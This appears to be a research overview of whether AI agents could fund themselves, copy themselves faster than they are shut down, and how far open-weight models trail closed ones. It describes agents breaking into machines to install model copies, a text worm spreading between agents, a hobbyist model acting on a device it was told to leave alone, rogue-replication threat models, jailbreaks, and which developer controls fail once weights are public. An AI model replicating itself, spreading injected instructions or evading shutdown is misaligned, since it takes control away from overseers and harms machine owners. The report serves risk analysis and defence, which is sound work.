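Qu and colleagues accept that self-funding is difficult now, but argue that an agent need only be profitable in a narrow field or for part of the time, and that falling costs will make more fields profitable. Their point about narrow fields is good, because an average across 240 varied projects is a poor guide to how well an agent that only edits audio would do. Their point about falling costs is weaker, because the prices agents can charge are likely to fall too.

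The ability to survive without constant profit may matter most. An agent that only kept its files on a $5-a-month server could last ten years on $600. Unlike a person, who has to keep eating, it could stop working until models got cheaper or a new kind of work appeared, and its savings would buy more inference each year. Truth Terminal's donation or the balance in Spore.fun's wallet would pay for centuries of waiting, provided that the host kept renting out the server and the money kept its value.

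There is no well-documented case of an agent covering its full costs for months through ordinary work. Andon Labs' 15 online businesses all lost money. Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and operating costs together. They show that self-funding is possible in principle and getting cheaper to attempt, but not that it is near.

Crime could raise an agent's income and lower its costs. The RLI doesn't measure what an agent could earn from phishing or spam, but Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue might discover that illegal work pays better. Theft can also reduce costs. OpenAI's agents, for example, paid nothing for the Hugging Face servers on which they ran their code. An agent that runs on stolen computing has hardly any server rent to cover, so it could break even on an income too low to support an agent that pays for its servers.

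Agents also don't have to support themselves to cause trouble. A person who wants an agent to run can pay for it, though Qu and colleagues expect that developers will usually want something in return. They describe three arrangements: the agent's copies could share one wallet with the developer, keep separate wallets and pay the developer a kind of tax, or keep all the money. They expect the first two to appear earlier because the developer profits from them. With a shared wallet, the developer can also hinder the agents by withdrawing the money. The first agents to cover their own costs will therefore probably still have a developer who profits from them, although a developer could release an independent agent as an experiment.

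Qu and colleagues respond to the objection that self-sovereign agents would be too rare to matter by arguing that early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) were also rare at first and had lasting effects. The comparison shows that small numbers don't guarantee safety. But malware spread by copying itself to machines that other people paid for, and its danger never depended on supporting itself financially. If one in a thousand of Automaton's registered agents had supported itself, there would have been 18 of them, each earning enough to rent a server and keep writing articles for tips. They would have become a serious problem only if they had turned to crime or used their surplus to make copies faster than anyone removed them.

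## Can agents copy themselves faster than they are shut down?

A population of agents grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down. Several experiments in 2026 tested copying under favourable conditions, but nobody in them was trying to shut the agents down.

AISI says the consequences could range from the minor annoyance of "a particularly malignant spam bot" to costly cyberattacks, and that the harm may be especially hard to reverse.

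### What an agent has to copy

An agent that runs an open-weight model can copy the weights and the harness to another machine and start both there. At one byte per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 27 gigabytes, and the new machine needs enough memory and processing power to run it. Closing an account at an AI company does not stop such a copy. Somebody has to disconnect the machine or remove the agent from it. Fixing security flaws and cancelling stolen passwords can keep the agent from getting in at all.

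An agent can also copy only its harness and send its requests to a model that a company rents out. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a forum essay, considers this possibility for agents like OpenClaw. The text files that define such an agent total about 50 kilobytes, roughly 500,000 times smaller than the weights in the example above, and the framework that runs it is free. The essay argues that current agents could copy themselves this way much more easily than they could copy a model, although it does not consider them a likely threat to humanity's existence. However, the company that runs the model can stop serving the copies if it can tell them apart from its other customers. An agent that loses access could then look for another company that rents out a similar open-weight model.

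Copying sometimes takes only a piece of text. An agent reads a message that contains instructions, follows them and passes the message to other agents, whose owners are already paying for their computing. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested this in a widely used agent framework with five models, and 63 percent of the attacks succeeded. The instructions also kept spreading from one agent to the next. The framework's own sandbox stopped the spread completely, but publicly visible configurations showed that operators rarely switched it on. The framework's developer could therefore do a lot to limit the spread by turning the sandbox on by default.

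### A simple model of growth

Suppose each copy makes new copies at a rate of b a day, and people shut copies down at a rate of d a day. If b is 0.2, a running copy makes a new one every five days on average. If d is 0.1, the average copy lasts ten days. As long as these rates stay constant and copies act independently, a population that starts with N₀ copies has an expected size after t days of

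N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

With these numbers, the population doubles in about 7 days (ln 2 / 0.1). On average, one copy would become about 1,100 in ten weeks.

The average conceals a lot of early failures, because someone may shut down the only copy before it has made another. Let q be the probability that a line started by one copy eventually dies out. Either somebody shuts the copy down before it reproduces, which has probability d/(b + d), or it makes a second copy, and then both lines have to die out separately. This gives

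q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

When b is greater than d, the solution is q = d/b. In the example, a line started by one copy has a 50 percent chance of dying out, and if it does, it is nearly always while the line is still small. A single agent that escapes by accident may therefore well disappear before anyone hears of it. If someone deliberately releases ten copies at once, and each starts a separate line, the probability that all ten lines die out is only 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent.

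If defenders get faster and d rises to 0.25, the average copy lasts four days, less than the five it needs to make another. The population then shrinks by about 5 percent a day. A thousand copies would fall to an average of one in 138 days (ln 1,000 / 0.05), with about an 82 percent chance that none were left. By then the population would have made about 4,000 more copies, so it can do a good deal of damage as it dies out.

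Defenders can stop the population from growing by getting the average lifetime of a copy below the average time it takes to make a new one, even if they don't catch every copy quickly. They can also slow the copying. An agent that pays for its own servers may run short of money, which would also slow its copying.

The same threshold applies to text that passes between agents. Suppose an infected agent contacts two others before its owner notices, and agents follow the text's instructions 63 percent of the time, the rate in *AgentWorm*. Each infection then leads to 1.26 new ones, and the text spreads. If half the agents had the sandbox switched on, the figure would be 0.63, and the text would die out.

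### Why the rates do not stay constant

Agents run out of machines. Suppose there are 10,000 computers that an agent can get into and use. As copies occupy more of them, each copy takes longer to find a free one. A common way to represent this is

dN/dt = b × N × (1 − N/10,000) − d × N

where dN/dt is the daily change in the number of copies. With b at 0.2 and d at 0.1, growth stops at 5,000 copies. At that point, agents take over machines exactly as fast as people clean them. This assumes that people remove the agent without repairing the flaw that let it in, so it can return. If they repair each machine as they clean it, the supply of hosts gradually runs out.

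Repairing machines in advance works even better. If owners had already fixed half of the 10,000 machines and the agent picked its targets at random, each copy would find a usable machine half as often. That would cut b to 0.1, the same as d, and the population would not grow. The repairs would therefore help protect the unrepaired machines too, as vaccination helps protect unvaccinated people.

Copies can also share a weakness that lets them all be shut down at once. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes the 2017 attack by WannaCry, a worm, which is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. Its code accidentally included a kill switch that halted the attack after seven hours, so a constant rate of removal would be a very poor description of what happened.

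AI agents may also share weaknesses, such as relying on the same rented model, containing the same bug or leaving the same recognisable file on every machine. A security company that finds such a signature can search for it on other machines. Suppose a cleanup removes 990 of 1,000 copies in one day. If the other ten lack the signature and defenders can't find them another way, the population will return to 1,000 in about 46 days at its old growth rate.

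Hammond and colleagues recommend a variety of models, but in an uncontrolled population that variety would make the agents harder to remove, because no single signature would match them all.

### From separate skills to a complete copy

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI released RepliBench, an early attempt to measure these abilities. It divides autonomous replication into obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, copying them to new computers and staying there for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models on 86 tasks. The models succeeded at many of these components and were improving quickly, but the researchers concluded that none yet posed a credible threat.

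Success rates on separate tasks can overstate how often an agent would complete the whole process. If an agent has an 80 percent chance of completing each of four stages, it completes all four only 41 percent of the time (0.8^4).

In May 2026, Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could break into another computer and start a working copy of a model there. An agent had to find and exploit a flaw, obtain login details, and start the model and its harness. The researchers built the vulnerable computers, using four kinds of flaw. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that ran on one data-centre graphics processor, copied itself in 33 percent of attempts. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 6 to 19 percent. Successful copies could then attack another machine.

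Closed models cannot access their own weights, so Palisade had them install Qwen's weights on the target. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Opus 4 had succeeded in about 5 percent in May 2025.

Opus's 81 percent success rate applies only to the first step, because Opus leaves a copy of Qwen on the new machine. After that, Qwen's lower success rate would determine how fast the population grew. Anthropic could cut off Opus but could not switch off the Qwen copies that Opus had started.

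Palisade also built a simulator that extrapolates from these results. According to the website Live in the Future, Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours under ideal conditions, which Palisade calls an upper bound. That means the number of copies doubles every 53 minutes.

The value of b depends on how many machines an agent tries and how many of them have a flaw it can use, as well as on its success rate in tests. Suppose an agent tries ten machines a day and breaks into a third of those that have such a flaw. If every machine has one, as in Palisade's test, the agent makes 3.3 copies a day. If only one machine in a hundred does, it makes a copy about once a month, and defenders who find the average copy within 30 days can stop the growth. Real agents might try far more than ten machines a day, although that would make them easier to notice.

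### The Toronto worm

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, published a larger experiment in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm that used an open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The worm examined each machine it encountered and devised its own attack, whereas older worms carry a fixed list of flaws to exploit.

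The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including office computers, servers and household-style devices. On average, it identified the weaknesses of 31.3 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm also read public advisories about three flaws that became known after the model was trained, and took control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines with those flaws.

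Only 44 percent of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. The rest usually failed because the model wrote faulty code. The worm still got into difficult machines because different copies kept attacking them until one succeeded.

Much of the experiment's design helped the worm. The researchers told it to spread and gave it a harness that broke the work into stages, along with ready-made tools for installing itself. They had also planted at least one flaw in every machine. The network had no antivirus software and nobody responded to the attack, so the takedown rate was zero throughout.

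The worm's computing was also partly simulated. Agents on weaker machines sent their requests to machines with graphics processors, which only 5 of the 33 machines were supposed to have. To save equipment, the researchers instead ran the models on a shared pool of processors outside the simulated network. In a separate test with real processors attached, the worm set up its own model and a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers argue that the worm has no single point of failure because surviving copies can share the remaining processors. However, disconnecting the few machines with graphics processors could leave all the other copies unable to work.

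The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, then slowed as the easy targets ran out. A network of 33 machines may be too small to show exponential growth, but the result is a reason to be careful about extrapolating from a few dozen machines to millions.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the experiment as stronger evidence that AI worms can adapt than that they can hide. The Toronto team had deliberately left out ways of avoiding detection. The paper also notes that isolating machines, patching them and cancelling stolen credentials would still block the worm's paths. Guan and colleagues do not dispute this, but argue that while repairing a single flaw could stop an older worm, one that works out new attacks can try a different attack.

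### Television boxes and a garage light

Household devices run AI models poorly, but they are numerous and their owners seldom inspect them. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe experiments at Anthropic in which they split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 television boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory and a price of about $55. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token reply would take about 21 minutes.

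In a separate test, Zhou and Freeman placed a worm on one of eight simulated devices and told it to spread to the rest. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). GLM-5.2 is much too large to run on a television box, so the test shows what a smaller model would have to match. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

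Copying may also become easier if agents leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that when small models did this, success at setting up a model on a device rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. In the growth model, b would then increase over time even if the AI model itself did not improve.

Zhou and Freeman think a population on such devices might double within days. If it doubled every three days when nobody removed copies, defenders would have to keep the average copy's lifetime below about four days to stop the growth. That is little time to find and remove a copy from a device that most people notice only when it stops working.

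Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, describes a hobbyist's test of the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on a small household computer. The model produced text faster than Saxton could read and met six of eight requirements. But when told to control only three listed devices and refuse requests for anything else, it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. The four-billion-parameter version was too large to run alongside the computer's normal work. For now, computers this small may therefore be limited to models that make elementary mistakes.

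### How much the researchers did for the agents

Min (2026) reported in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that Palisade's researchers called autonomous AI self-replication "no longer hypothetical". Security specialists interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, however, were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about AI going out of control on its own. After the Toronto study, Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, also found that some experts saw no reason to panic.

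Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, criticized Anthropic's experiments most directly. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents were told to spread, and that the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, and even so it had not demonstrated the headline claim. Zhou and Freeman had themselves described the results as an upper bound because of the missing password.

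Kurtzer's objection about passwords is a good one, and it applies less strongly to the Palisade and Toronto experiments, where the agents had to break in but the researchers had made sure there was a way in. All three experiments probably overestimate b for a well-defended network, but they may be more accurate for neglected equipment.

How much the objection about instructions matters depends on the danger being considered. No agent in these experiments decided by itself to spread, so the experiments are not evidence that an agent told to run a phone shop would start copying itself. But the growth model's result is the same whether the goal came from the agent or from a criminal. Someone who releases a worm that runs on stolen machines may be no more able to stop it than anyone else.

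### METR's rogue replication scenario

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) examines a longer version of this scenario, in which agents acquire resources, multiply and spread across hidden groups of computers. METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut these groups down, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary of the analysis, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*.

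Well-hidden agents could multiply even if they copied themselves slowly. If the copying rate b were only 0.02 a day and the shutdown rate d were 0.01, the population would take 69 days to double, but ten copies would become 10,000 in a little under two years.

METR nevertheless gave lower priority to a separate test threshold for rogue replication, though it did not find that the scenario was impossible. It focused instead on more basic abilities, such as adapting to new circumstances and working autonomously. This was a sensible use of limited effort, because an agent without those abilities could hardly run a hidden network of computers, and because they are relevant to many other dangers too.

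The Toronto experiment shows a gap in that approach. Its model was too weak to manage the attack without help, but the harness supplied much of the missing structure and knowledge. A test of a model's general autonomy could miss this, because a specialised harness can make a mediocre model good at one thing. The best closed models have also become far better at installing a copy, and an agent that uses an open-weight model does not need to steal the weights.

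METR has shifted its focus toward AI developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of rogue deployments inside AI companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. There, the company owns the computers and can switch them off once it notices a rogue deployment. No company has that control over hidden copies on other people's machines, and the practical difficulty METR described in 2024 remains.

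### A worm in the wild by July 2027?

One forecast on an online forum is that a self-replicating worm driven by a language model will be in the wild by July 2027. Nobody appears to have reported one by early December 2026. In October, Zhou and Freeman wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." The OpenClaw attack came close in scale, but it did not need the installed agents to make further copies.

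Whether the forecast comes true may depend on what counts as a worm. The easiest worm to release would be text that spreads between agents, since it needs no stolen hardware and has already worked in a realistic test. A worm that carries its own model weights is harder to build, but a small one could survive on badly secured machines without any new hacking technique.

Halstead and Righetti note that individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005, some of which reached tens of millions of systems, but that better security has since made such large outbreaks much harder to cause. They argue that the main obstacle is now obtaining an "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that gives an attacker extensive control without anyone clicking on anything. WannaCry used one that someone had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

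Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such exploits within three months. Each round of the survey had 17 to 21 participants. The median expert said 2031 and the median forecaster said 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the estimates conservative. They don't think the threshold has been met, because nobody has publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of the same ability would meet it.

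## How close are open-weight models to the best closed ones?

Halstead and Righetti's concern about worms depends on how soon anyone can download a model that hacks as well as Claude Mythos. Researchers call such a delay a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from just over one month to ten months, mostly because researchers used different tests and different rules for when the lag starts and ends.

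### How to measure a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the public release of an open-weight model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of many tests. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level.

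By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. An estimate made on the day of a major release will therefore usually be lower than an average over several months. The lag also depends on which release date is used. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October. On that day it was 52 days behind Fable 5.1, but nobody could download it.

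Epoch AI averaged out these ups and downs using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates one ability score for each model from its results on many tests, adjusting for each test's difficulty. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The lag between that date and the day in question averaged four months. This counts a statistical tie as a match. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months.

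### Why the estimates differ

Tests of hacking skill tend to give longer lags. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, but a long attack is closer to what an uncontrolled agent would have to do. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill.

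The Decoder reported that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 5.7 months in a Lyptus Research study of hacking tasks, which measured a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The length of task that the best models could complete was also doubling every 5.7 months, so open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as closed ones could.

The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. A forum analysis of 17 tests measured how long open-weight models took to reach each score that a closed model had already reached. The lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, probably because developers train their models on public questions or close imitations of them. However, private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions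 secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score.

Even general indexes can give different gaps for the same model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary calculation of its Epoch score. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is good at both.

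Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides recent history into eras, each of which began when a closed model introduced a major advance. Open-weight models caught up with the first reasoning model in 8.5 months and with the first reliable agent in 4.8 months. AISI also found that the gap in hacking was narrowing. But Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four, and the forum analysis found that the lag had been growing since January 2025.

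These findings can be reconciled because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long an open-weight model takes to match the first model of an era, and by then closed models have improved. That time can shrink while the lag behind the newest closed model stays constant or even grows. The researchers also compare only three eras. Raschka's figures for lags at release show no steady trend, with 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

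### What unreleased models add

These estimates count from a closed model's release, but its developer had the model earlier. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released the related model Fable 5 to the public. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it. The last column of the table adds 114 days to each estimate to illustrate how far open-weight models might be behind developers' unreleased models. The actual delay before release varies by model.

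| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months | With 114 days added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, averaged over five months | About 4 | About 8 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking skill of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | 10 to 11 |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking skill of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | 8 to 11 |
| Forum analysis, 2026 | Scores on 17 tests | 8 to 10 on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones | 12 to 14 private, 8 to 10 public |
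| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 | About 7 |

Counting an unreleased model lengthens the lag only if that model reached the open-weight model's level before any released model did. If it is just far stronger than every other model, the difference in ability grows but the lag stays the same. For example, scaling01 found that including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected users, did not change Kimi K3's lag, because Kimi K3 was well below it.

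Open-weight models can also seem to catch up when companies hold back their best closed models. If companies stopped releasing those models, the public frontier would stop advancing, and the measured lag could fall to zero even while the companies' unreleased models kept improving. scaling01 thinks this is the most likely explanation for Kimi K3's strong showing in July.

### Two meanings of "match"

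People who ask whether open-weight models will match closed ones may mean parity, where the best open-weight model is as good as the best closed model at the same time. Or they may mean reaching a fixed level of capability that makes some harm possible, such as the ability to write a working attack on a web browser. Closed models may be far beyond that level by then.

Suppose the best closed model scores 160 and gains two points a month, and open-weight models follow four months behind. They are then always eight points behind, which is the average gap that Epoch AI measured, and they never reach parity. But if some harm becomes possible at a score of 170, closed models get there in five months and open-weight models in nine. In general, if closed models reach a level at time T and the lag is L, open-weight models reach it at

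T + L

If open-weight models gained only one point a month, they would fall further behind the best closed models but still reach 170 in a year and a half.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. That summer, AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump. About five months after Anthropic's announcement, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks.

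Fasano and colleagues published this through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a test by Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users, which made the task easier. GLM-5.3 built these attacks even though Barry found it still more than half a year behind the best closed models.

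A claim about whether open-weight models match the best closed ones can therefore be mistaken for a claim about whether they are good enough to do harm. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged the earlier GLM-5.2 to be significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. This is evidence against parity, but it doesn't settle whether GLM-5.2 was good enough to do harm. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), published the same month Z.ai released GLM-5.2, argued that progress in open-weight models had made it pointless to debate who should have access to Mythos. That goes too far if defenders can use the months before open-weight models catch up to prepare.

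For uncontrolled agents, reaching a fixed level of capability usually matters more than matching the best closed models. An agent that copies itself to neglected computers needs to be good enough to get into them, and it gains nothing from equalling the newest closed model. Parity matters more to defenders, who benefit from having better models than their attackers. Defenders can also raise the level of skill an attack needs by repairing the easiest flaws.

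### Who can run the weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it at a useful speed normally means keeping all the weights in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs). The memory this takes is

bytes of memory = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Developers often shrink a model by rounding each parameter to 4 bits, which usually makes it slightly less accurate. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them requires at least 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits per parameter, it would take 70. The model also uses some memory for the text it is processing, so the real requirement is higher.

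A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and 54 gigabytes at 16 bits, so it fits on one such GPU at either precision.

Newer GPUs reduce the number of processors needed but not the expense. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so five of them could hold Kimi K3. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) gives a rental price of $7.19 per GPU per hour, which comes to about $36 an hour for five, or $26,000 a month. A company or a well-funded criminal group could pay that, and many agents could share the same processors. A single agent renting them alone with $600 in savings would run out in less than 17 hours.

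An agent can avoid this expense by paying a hosting company for each token. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But the hosting company can refuse to serve the agent.

A model's size also affects how an uncontrolled population could spread. If each copy had to run its own Kimi K3, the population could spread only to large servers, which are relatively few. Copies of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in Palisade's experiment could run on any machine with one good GPU.

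### How small models inherit abilities

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU match the frontier within a year.

One reason is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A developer gives a large model many thousands of tasks, records its answers and trains a smaller model to produce similar answers. The smaller model gets worked examples from the start, whereas the large one may have needed much trial and error to learn these tasks.

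Publishing a very large model can help even people who can't run it. Someone with enough GPUs can distil Kimi K3 into a model that fits on a single GPU and publish that too, and Moonshot cannot stop them.

If the one-year pattern held for hacking, a model on a single consumer GPU could build complete attacks by about April 2027, a year after Mythos Preview. That date is a rough guess because the pattern comes from general tests. It may not hold for tasks with many steps, which small models still handled badly in Zhou and Freeman's experiments.

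### Compute and copying

The leading closed developers' most obvious advantage is computing power for training. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, where most of the best open-weight models come from.

However, a developer needs much less computing to follow than to lead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24, or one eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5. That model came out less than six months later and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if it is considerably too high, GPT-5 still took much more computing than Kimi K2.5.

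Laboratories that follow the leaders use less computing power partly because they already know which approaches work. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed laboratory makes an advance and others work out how it was done. The newsletter Interconnects credits Moonshot for applying known methods well, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI.

Distilling a closed model is another way to save. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has repeatedly traced large-scale distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories, and concludes that distillation accounts for some of their progress, though nobody outside the laboratories knows how much. The Business Times reports that safeguards against distillation are beginning to work. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date, partly because of these safeguards, according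 to a person familiar with the matter.

Distillation also has a built-in delay, because competitors can't collect answers from a model while its developer keeps it to itself.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Chinese developers have worked around American limits on chip exports by renting computing power in other countries. A US rule restricting this took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department bureau that issued it said the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

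Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now require a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is a qualifying company with American headquarters.

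Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. The rule could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. Anonymous sources made these forecasts a week after the rule took effect, and some data centres may still get licences.

A longer interval between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were no further behind at release. If Moonshot were the only open-weight developer and each of its models came out two months behind, releasing every six months would let the lag grow from two months to eight before each new release, for an average of five. Releasing once a year would let it grow to fourteen, for an average of eight. Other developers' releases would reduce this effect, but a shortage of computing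 power might also make each new model weaker. The rule does not affect Kimi K3.1 Pro or any other model whose weights are already public.

### The choice to publish

Open-weight models stay close to the frontier only as long as some capable developer is willing to publish its models' weights, and developers sometimes change their minds. According to Epoch AI's data, Alibaba, which has published many Qwen models, kept Qwen3-Max behind a paid service. Meta did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026 after publishing several generations of Llama.

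Other companies have commercial reasons to publish open models. Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family because it expects customizable AI to increase demand for its chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

The lag depends on the best open-weight model, so one company willing to publish its weights can keep the lag short. Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December 2026, and two days later Raschka estimated that it was 177 days behind the closed frontier. Even if no Chinese developer had published anything, the lag would have been only about six months.

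## Which controls survive the publication of a model's weights?

When Amazon published the weights of Ergo, it gave up most of its power over how people use the model. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, monitoring, filters and user bans require control over access, so a developer can't apply them to everyone once the weights are public.

How much this matters depends on the operator. A shopkeeper who downloads GLM-5.2 and tells it to make money will probably leave its trained refusals in place, because removing them takes effort and he has no reason to do it, but a criminal does. Some controls therefore still reduce accidents even when they no longer prevent deliberate misuse.

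### What each control needs

| Control | What it needs in order to work | Once anyone can run the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | Requests pass through the developer's servers | Fails on private hardware |
| Account bans | Users need an account with the developer | Fails, because a banned user can run a downloaded copy |
| Input and output filters | Users cannot switch the filters off | Fails against determined users, but careful operators can add their own |
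| Trained refusals | Nobody retrains the model to remove them | Weakens, because it depends on users leaving the model alone |
| Customer checks | The developer decides who gets access | Fails |
| Staged access | Early users cannot pass the model on | Survives until publication, then ends |
| Withdrawal or correction | The developer controls every copy | Fails for copies that people already have |
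| Filtering of training data | The missing knowledge is hard to put back | Largely survives for narrow subjects |
| Tamper-resistant training | Retraining the model stays difficult | Weakens, because known methods have not held up well |

Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 both had this problem, because the research organisation Far.ai discovered universal jailbreaks for them by the hundreds. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards on many subjects. But xAI and Google can block a jailbreak for every user once they know about it.

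The same is true of faults that have nothing to do with misuse. Suppose a developer discovers that its model lies to suppliers whenever money is short. If the model is closed, the developer can replace it for every agent on the same day, but if the weights are public, it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. An agent still running after its owner went bankrupt would keep using the old version.

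Staged access means giving a model to trusted users before everyone else. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, letting selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Two weeks later, Z.ai published the weights under a licence that permits almost any use. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict their best hacking models, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes their approach as permanent, because organisations have to register for access.

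Two weeks gives defenders little time to repair software. If they fixed a hypothetical 5 percent of the remaining vulnerable machines each week, about 90 percent would still be vulnerable after two weeks (0.95^2) and about 34 percent after 21 weeks (0.95^21), roughly the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its report on GLM-5.3. A short delay therefore helps only if the partners find the most important flaws quickly.

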